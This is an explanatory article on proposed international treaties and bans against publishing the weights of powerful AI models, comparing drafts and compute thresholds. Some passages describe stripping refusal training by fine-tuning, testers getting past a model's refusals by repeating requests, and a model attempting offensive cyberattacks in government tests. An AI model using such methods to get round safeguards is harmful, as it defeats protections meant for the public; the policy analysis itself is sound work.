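# Proposed international bans on releasing the weights of powerful AI models

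## Open weights and why their release cannot be undone

Several safety organisations and scholars have drafted treaties or campaign plans that would ban publishing the weights of AI models above a set threshold. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The large language models behind services such as ChatGPT have billions of them. One model that the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025 has 235 billion, according to the research institute Epoch AI. At one byte each, they would take up about 235 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

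The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep this file private. Customers send questions through a website or a programming interface (API), and the model runs on the developer's computers. This is called hosted access, and a model the public can reach only this way is closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to approved applicants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) therefore treats access as a spectrum, but draws the important line where the public can download the weights.

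"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a model open publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for a ban on publishing weights, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and alter it.

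### What the downloader gains and the developer loses

Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machines, so nothing they type reaches the developer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, counts this among the benefits of open weights. It adds that users can adapt such a model to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

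Hardware limits who can use released weights, though not for long. The largest published models need specialised machines, while smaller ones run on a personal device. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate by Somala and Emberson that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models of a given time within a year or less.

The developer also loses its means of control. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can log them and block dangerous ones with a classifier (a program that flags such requests). It can close the accounts of customers who keep trying. If someone finds a way round these defences, the developer can patch them for every user at once, and as a last resort it can switch the model off. Zhang notes that none of these interventions is possible once people have downloaded the weights.

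Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this is one safeguard that remains after release because it is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples so that its behaviour shifts towards them. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else could fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with harmful requests until it stops refusing. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible by anyone with the weights, and Özcan and colleagues say that reversing it takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite a study in which well-meaning users could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

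Some published models hardly need such treatment. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

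Licences are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can seldom enforce such terms.

Publishing weights therefore cannot be undone. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work on machines the developer cannot see, and their owners can pass them on. Withholding weights without good reason is easier to correct, because the developer can publish them later. Tests before release therefore matter more for an open model than for a hosted one, where the developer can still act on what it learns after release.

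### How developers build models, and how others rebuild them

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, a very large run, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training covers all later training, which turns this predictor into an assistant, improves its coding or reasoning, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is part of post-training, and outsiders can do it too.

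Post-training alone can improve a model substantially. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said, in a passage that noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes, that it used the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. If the company's account is right, the public already had the raw material for GLM-5.3 before Z.ai made it, since the weights of GLM-5.2 were out by June.

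Two other techniques produce new models from old ones. Merging combines the weights of several models of the same design into one, for instance by averaging corresponding weights, and needs little or no further training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It requires only those outputs, not the weights, so a closed model can be the source. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many observers believe Chinese developers made much of their recent progress this way, but that several of the companies deny it. A model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or distillation is a derivative of it.

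The size of a training run is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about 665 years to do that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

A model trained with less computation can be more capable than one trained with more. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, a little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total. It scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, compared with 126 for GPT-4. It also slightly outscores Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released half a year earlier with about 86 times as much computation, although Epoch AI marks its figure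 for Grok 4 as speculative and the margins of error on the two scores overlap almost entirely. Better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, and any rule that sets its threshold in FLOP has to account for that.

### How far published models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI does this with its general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does it with Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one result from CAISI's own measure.

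| Source | Reading | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
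| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Much of the variation in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's overall measure and five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, was similar in general ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in hacking ability to one from February 2026. These results suggest that open models lag less in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's two estimates suggest the opposite, so the question remains unsettled.

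The shorter estimates may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones, whose questions developers can see, understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score with unreleased models well before the date in his chart. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the best performance from the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. According to the LessWrong analysis, open models may also do worse than they should when testers run them through third-party hosts.

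Cyberattack tests show what the models can do more clearly than a lag in months does. UK AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across some 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11; Kimi K3, which is a month newer, reached step 17; and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders, and the two institutes call their results preliminary. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any program on the target,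 while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Zhang cites biology tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten know-how.

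Whether the lag is growing or shrinking is as disputed as its size. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Since then the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as a result. It reported Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 65 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a week later, seems short for so wide a gap, but it uses a different index and measures time rather than points. A strong new closed model widens the gap in points on the day it appears, while the lag in days grows gradually until the next open model arrives. The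 nine-month lag is a forecast, and most measurements so far fall between three and eight months.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it was the strongest open-weight model by Raschka's measure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led on hacking in Epoch AI's October reading. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) also lists DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series among the most capable. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the Chinese leader. Its weights came out on 1 December. The French company Mistral published its Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

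### Why the question is international

Most developers post their models' weights on Hugging Face, a website that already held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. As soon as weights are posted there, users abroad can download them as easily as users at home. A national rule on publication binds only developers within that country's jurisdiction. An American ban could stop Amazon from publishing the successor to Ergo but would not bind Moonshot AI, and a Chinese ban would not bind Amazon or Mistral.

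Governments have so far agreed on very little. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, in law or in industry, for deciding when a developer may publish weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The White House's voluntary 2026 framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's August article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

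Hedlin concludes that the United States should not ban open-weight models. He argues that a ban would hand the market to Chinese developers and leave the world with less safe models than if American companies competed and shared their safety methods. Supporters of a treaty also start from the fact that weights cross borders, but they conclude that states should restrict publication together. Either way, the outcome depends on whether the countries with the leading developers, especially the United States and China, would accept the same limit at the same time, since a single country outside the agreement could supply everyone else.

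## What each proposal forbids

A treaty can keep weights off the internet in four ways. It can ban publishing them. It can ban training runs above a certain size, so that nobody has a new model of that size to publish. It can let developers build powerful models only under a licence or audit whose terms a published model cannot meet. Or it can make publication depend on how each finished model performs in tests. Most proposals rely on training bans or licences, and three of the main drafts do not list publishing weights among the acts they forbid.

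Researchers and campaigners wrote these texts as examples for governments to adapt, and none of them is law. Treaties bind states rather than companies, so under the treaty drafts each government would promise to pass laws controlling the developers on its territory.

### Bans on publication

The bluntest proposal comes from a 2024 action plan that Gladstone AI, an American company, wrote for the US State Department. The plan, which was advice to one government rather than a draft treaty, reportedly urged the US to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models. Under such a ban, a company could still train a powerful model and sell hosted access to it. The ban would have little effect on developers that already keep their weights private but a large effect on those that publish their best models.

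*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) comes close to proposing an express ban on releasing weights. Its "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" sets a compute limit called the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Article II(1) requires states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above this threshold.

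The bans on development and deployment would apply to the company. The ban on transfer would cover whoever uploads the weights and arguably the website that hosts them, while the bans on possession and use would cover everyone who downloads them. Because possession would be unlawful, the treaty would still apply to copies of a model that a company outside it published or a thief leaked. Each party to the treaty would have to stop people on its territory from keeping a copy.

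The draft defines artificial intelligence in six overlapping ways, none of which mentions weights, so a publisher could claim that a file of numbers is not an AI "system" until somebody runs it. Adding a definition that explicitly covers weights would settle the point.

Article II(4) bans developing or using human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, whatever their size. If such a model existed below the compute threshold, this clause would forbid using it but not passing it on.

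Miotti borrowed some of his principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the first, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer such weapons to any recipient, and under the second, parties promise not to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. A ban on publishing weights could use the same wording. The comparison is weaker in practice, because a state that hands over a warhead has one fewer, while a single upload can supply any number of people.

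### Bans on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much longer draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.

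In Article IV, the main prohibition, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A lower limit applies to post-training, including further training of models that existed before the agreement. For new runs somewhat below the main limit, a developer must report its code and data in advance and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

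The first ten articles contain no clause on publishing weights. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the other five as covering disputes, action against violators, tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal. The omission follows from MIRI's argument that governments should control the hardware developers need for training, because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Governments can count chips far more easily than copies of a file. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

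Scher and colleagues also want to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, they argue, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive measures. If its weights were published, that control would have to extend to private computers. But if the training limit is low enough, every new model developers may still build is safe to publish, and a separate ban on publishing weights would add nothing.

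This reasoning does not cover models that companies have already trained but kept private. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their limit in mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the many that are already public, so they restrict further training of those models. But the owner of a closed model could upload its original weights the day after the agreement took effect without breaking Article IV. Although Article I contains a general duty not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, it applies to such activities "as described in this Agreement", and the articles that describe them do not include publication.

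Developers could also publish whatever they trained lawfully. The Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement day to day, may authorise runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Nothing in the text prevents the developer from publishing the result, though the body could presumably make secrecy a condition. The two inspectors could likewise refuse a medium-sized run because the developer planned to release the model, but the text doesn't require them to.

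These gaps would matter more as methods improved. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at the limit will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. Their proposal therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. A lower limit would stop the next training run above it, but people would still have the weights they had downloaded under the old one.

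The draft restricts chips, research and test details more strictly than weights. Article VI forbids parties to transfer AI chips without authorisation, with a presumption that the technical body will refuse transfers to outsiders. Article VIII bars them from publishing prohibited research. When the technical body tests a new model under Article XIII, it keeps the details secret by default, even though the model's weights could be on a public website. Governments could close this gap by applying the chip rule to weights. They might not need a formal amendment, because the technical body may extend the draft's list of "dangerous AI activities", subject to an American or Chinese veto.

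Other proposals ban the training of powerful models by all but one developer. Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation bars companies from training models above a compute limit but lets a joint international laboratory do so, up to a second, higher limit that applies to everyone. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, with limits based on risk instead of compute. Under either scheme, companies would have no new models above the lower limit to release. The joint laboratory would have such models, so its secrecy rules would determine whether the public received the weights.

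### Licences, audits and safety cases

The developer of a hosted model can meet duties that the developer of a published one cannot, because it can still monitor, correct and withdraw the model. Miotti's treaty imposes such duties for models between the Moratorium Threshold and the much lower Danger Threshold. Anyone "developing or using" such a system must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, for instance on information security, risk assessment and outside auditing. An open-weight developer would struggle to comply, because it cannot secure a file it has posted publicly or make anonymous users prove anything to a regulator.

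Article IV of the same treaty also requires each government to prepare, and regularly test, a plan for stopping the spread of a dangerous model. Miotti's example is withdrawing API access, which has no effect on copies that people already hold. A government that had allowed a model's weights to be published would therefore have no workable plan to test.

The draft leaves each state to decide which safeguards are appropriate, so these duties prevent publication only where regulators interpret them that way. A government that favours open models could decide that thorough testing before release is enough, and the same release could then be allowed in one country and effectively forbidden in another. Express bans avoid this problem because they specify whether publication is lawful.

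*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals that researchers had put forward since 2023 and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and its members would have to include the United States and China. Government testing institutes such as AISI would set a compute threshold and periodically examine each model above it during development, with access to the model's internal workings. Developers of these models would also undergo audits of their security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike Bilge, Scholefield and colleagues allow no exemption for an international laboratory.

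The treaty's proposed terms do not mention publication. An institute assessing the risk of misuse ought to ask whether the developer intends to release the weights, but the treaty does not require it to. The remedy is also a poor fit, because pausing development stops further training but does not prevent a developer from publishing a finished model.

The security audits seem inconsistent with this omission. Scholefield and colleagues explain that many proposals include information-security rules because an attacker who obtained the weights could remove safety filters and make the model more dangerous. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same. It makes little sense for a treaty to require a developer to protect weights from theft but allow the developer to publish them. An auditor might well conclude that publication is forbidden, but the treaty would be clearer if it explicitly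 prohibited it.

Some researchers propose requiring developers to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks stay below a limit set by the regulator. This could restrict publication without mentioning weights. A developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability, and AISI has published an outline of such an argument for hacking. That argument can still hold after publication, at least until somebody fine-tunes the model to acquire the ability. A case that relies on monitoring users or closing accounts fails as soon as the weights are published. Developers could therefore publish weaker models but would find it very hard to justify publishing a model with dangerous abilities.

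How strict this would be depends on whether developers must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, with Luca Righetti, who wants tests persuasive enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. AISI has cautioned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so few powerful models could pass if developers bore the burden of proof. If regulators bore it, publication would remain lawful until they had convincing evidence of danger, which may come too late for open weights.

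Three further proposals also control development through tests or licences:

- PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed a treaty in 2024 that would create an international AI safety agency. Above its threshold, tests for dangerous abilities would help to decide whether a developer could continue building a model or deploy it. The group's priority is to bring in the United States and China, followed by the European Union.
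- Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries whose rules meet common standards. Firms would need a licence to train large models, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A free download is an awkward case for such trade rules, because nobody sells anything and no shipment passes through customs.
- ControlAI, a campaign organisation, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, with Miotti and Bilge among its authors. The plan would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years and would license the development of less powerful systems. Under a licensing system, the conditions of the licence determine whether its holder may publish.

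States could also postpone the decision on open weights. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a framework convention, a broad treaty to which states later add detailed agreements, or protocols, and they list nine possible subjects. States could add a protocol on weights once they agreed which models to restrict. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos also favour this form but warn that such a treaty may be too broad. They recommend naming the intended protocols at the start and setting a timetable for negotiating them, because a promise to deal with open weights later might otherwise not bind any state.

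### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose the mildest scheme. They would let developers publish most models freely and would impose limits only as the risks rose. To show the effect of having no common release standard, they compare two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1 model, whose weights were public, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure that risk, so the comparison cannot show that R1 was equally dangerous.

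Under the scheme, AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry to define dangerous abilities and tests for them. A model that exceeded the safety limits but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked. The UK Biobank, a store of health data, already gives access on similar terms. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting with a model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable for any of these arrangements, in which case most of the world would have no access to them.

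A researcher with a restricted download has a complete copy of the weights, and one careless or dishonest recipient could make it public. Özcan and colleagues would hold recipients to security standards to reduce that danger. A sandbox keeps the weights with its operator, but it limits what researchers can do and costs money to run.

Better technical protection could allow more models into the open tier. Özcan and colleagues describe tamper-resistant training, which makes safeguards harder to remove, and a method for encrypting a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it. They also discuss unlearning, which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. All three methods are still at an early stage.

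This proposal makes recommendations, mainly to developers and testing institutes, and creates no treaty obligations. Özcan and colleagues would like global standards through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization but think that process is too slow to wait for. A company could ignore the tiers until states made them law.

### The proposals compared

The table groups the proposals by the main legal technique each one uses. Miotti's treaty could also appear under licences because of its Danger Threshold.

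| Proposal | Technique | Addressed to | Main act forbidden | Effect on publishing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Publication ban | The US government | Publishing powerful weights | Reported direct ban |
| Miotti, 2023 | Ban on transfer and training | All states | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above a compute line | Covers uploaders and downloaders, though it does not name weights |
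| Bilge, 2023 | Training ban | States | Training large models outside a joint laboratory | Leaves companies with no new large models to publish |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Training ban | States | Developing high-risk models outside a joint laboratory | Similar to Bilge's treaty, with a line based on risk |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training ban | The US and China, then other states | Training and post-training above compute limits | Stops new large models but not the upload of older ones |
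| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Licence | Governments | Building superintelligence | Depends on licence conditions |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Licence | States seeking certification | Training large models without a licence | Depends on licence conditions |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Tests | The US and China first, then the EU | Continuing with a model that fails its tests | Could stop a model before release |
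| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Audit | States, including the US and China | Continuing development despite unacceptable risk | No clause on publication |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Tiers | Developers and testing institutes | Open release of models above safety limits | Restricts access according to risk |

The drafts also differ on stolen and leaked weights. Miotti's ban on possession would cover a stolen copy of a model above the Moratorium Threshold, and his information-security rules would apply to smaller models. Scholefield and colleagues try to prevent theft through audits, but their terms do not outlaw keeping or passing on a stolen copy. Trager and colleagues and Cass-Beggs and colleagues also include security requirements for developers. The MIRI draft restricts access to and copying of the training data that inspectors see, but Article IV does not require developers to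 guard the weights. This fits the draft's focus on training, but it leaves theft uncovered, as it does deliberate publication.

### One model under the proposals

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice of technique matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to train it and publish the weights after one of these proposals became law.

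Miotti's treaty would have stopped the project under Article II(1), since the model is about five times over the initial Moratorium Threshold. The MIRI draft would have stopped it under Article IV. Bilge's lower limit is 10²³ FLOP and his absolute limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵, so only the joint laboratory could have built the model. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴, so OpenAI would have needed a licence.

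The effect of PauseAI's proposal is less certain. gpt-oss-120b falls below its compute figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the threshold also mentions abilities that developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4. If meeting that criterion is enough, the model would probably have needed to pass the tests. The conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues has no fixed threshold. If the institutes had set one below this model's size, OpenAI would have needed to convince them that the risk was acceptable before it could publish the weights.

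Under the tiered scheme, the result would also have depended on testing. OpenAI said it would assess the model against its own safety framework, and it delayed the release over safety concerns. Özcan and colleagues regard this as a useful precedent but note that the process was voluntary and had no outside oversight. With common standards, an outside body could have helped set the limits that decided whether OpenAI released the weights.

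The answers would change if OpenAI had already trained the model and only had to upload it. Article IV of the MIRI draft would no longer help, because it regulates training, which would be finished. The conditional treaty would have little left to pause. Miotti's treaty would still forbid the transfer, and anyone in a member state who downloaded the file would possess it unlawfully. An express ban such as Gladstone AI's would also apply if its definition of a powerful model included this one.

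## How the proposals set their thresholds

A ban on powerful models needs a rule for deciding which models count as powerful. Most of the treaty drafts use a compute threshold, based on the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. AI companies' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, based on what a model can do in tests, such as whether it can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. A government could also use a relative threshold, comparing each new model with those already public and blocking its release only if it would give people dangerous capabilities they can't already get.

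Which of these thresholds works depends on when the rule has to apply. A training ban requires regulators to decide before the run starts, when they have no model to test, whereas a release ban lets them test the finished model first. The case for a compute threshold is therefore stronger for a training ban than for a ban on release alone. But if regulators wait until training is finished, a dangerous model may already exist, and somebody could steal or leak it.

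### What each threshold measures and misses

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Critics of compute thresholds, such as Sara Hooker, stress that this pattern is drawn from past results and could fail to hold. The main advantage of compute as a measure is that governments can count the chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider compute thresholds necessary but imperfect, and would use them to pick out models for closer examination.

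A FLOP total doesn't account for the quality of the training data, the efficiency of the methods or the purpose of the model. Some researchers would add such factors to the threshold, but architecture is hard to quantify and there is no standard measure of data quality. PauseAI's threshold includes the number of parameters, which is easy to read from a published file but is a crude measure. Özcan and colleagues, who treat size as only a proxy for ability and risk, found in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

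Capability thresholds are more closely tied than compute thresholds to the harm that regulators want to prevent. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options for biology. A risk threshold would directly limit the probability and severity of harm, but nobody can calculate either with much confidence. Compute is easier to measure but a worse guide to risk. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a good compromise. However, testers find only the abilities they look for, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm.

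A relative threshold is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. This suits open weights because withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already download one that is at least as good. Comparing a model with existing ones is also easier than proving that it is dangerous in absolute terms.

If a threshold is set relative to the best public model, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule let developers publish any model that scored up to 3 points above the best public one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, so eight lawful releases could cover the gap. A country outside the treaty could also raise the baseline by publishing a strong model, and developers in member countries could then lawfully match it.

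A treaty could avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed reference. PauseAI does something similar with GPT-4, but concedes that a new model's abilities are hard to predict and the clause may be hard to enforce. A fixed reference also loses the main advantage of a relative rule, because the public will eventually have models better than the reference, and the rule will still forbid new ones that are equally good.

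### The MIRI numbers

Article IV of the MIRI draft sets its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues call the Strict Threshold, and a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Reporting and approval rules start at 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. The draft defines training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters through learning or search, which includes the first large run, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

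A training run's FLOP total depends on how a rule counts operations of different precision. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. Under the MIRI rule, the total is either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower the total, and each 32-bit operation would presumably count twice.

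Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting shorter ones. His treaty and the MIRI draft both set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but if regulators converted in proportion to bit length, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would be exactly at his treaty's limit and at four times the MIRI draft's.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by a model's abilities. They use compute instead because they think nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, either. They chose a cautious threshold because they think setting it too high would have enormous consequences. It is slightly below the compute used to train models near the leading edge in August 2025, which leaves a buffer in case methods improve. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study.

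They also point to arms-control treaties with numerical caps. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a number leaves less room for argument than a phrase would. There is also a precedent for setting a cap below what already exists, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced its signatories to scrap dozens of warships. The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because a kiloton is the same in every decade, whereas developers get more ability from each FLOP as their methods improve.

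The two lower thresholds reflect what small groups can do. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident, and a secret run up to the main limit would be impractical. By the same calculation, however, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in about ten weeks, which a determined group might find practical.

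Most of the well-known open-weight models exceed the main threshold. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the difference between the two rounded estimates suggests that this step alone would have exceeded the post-training limit. Epoch AI's estimates put Kimi K2.5 at almost six times the main threshold and GPT-4 at 21 times. Grok 4 may be at about 500 times.

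### The lines in the other drafts

National laws have set higher thresholds than most treaty drafts. The European Union's AI Act applies its rules on "systemic risk" to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order from 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have used the same threshold. Several of the treaty drafts are also stricter because they impose a ban, whereas these measures impose duties on developers. The table gives the treaty figures, which for Bilge, Trager, PauseAI and Cass-Beggs come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

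| Proposal | Where duties begin | Where prohibition begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP: developers must show safeguards | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP: report and approval | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP: only a joint laboratory may train | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for everyone |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP: licence | No fixed ceiling |
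| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP, with parameters and expected ability: tests | When a model fails its tests |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Above "tolerable" risk: only a joint laboratory may develop | "Unacceptable" risk |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute level that safety institutes choose: audits | When institutes find unacceptable risk |

The highest threshold at which duties begin is 10,000 times the lowest. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a single H100 would reach Miotti's lower threshold in about twelve days, so the duties he proposes would apply to many university laboratories and small companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no numerical threshold. Their terms will not go out of date as methods improve, but governments would have to agree on how much risk is tolerable before anyone could apply them.

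### How a fixed line drifts

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year.

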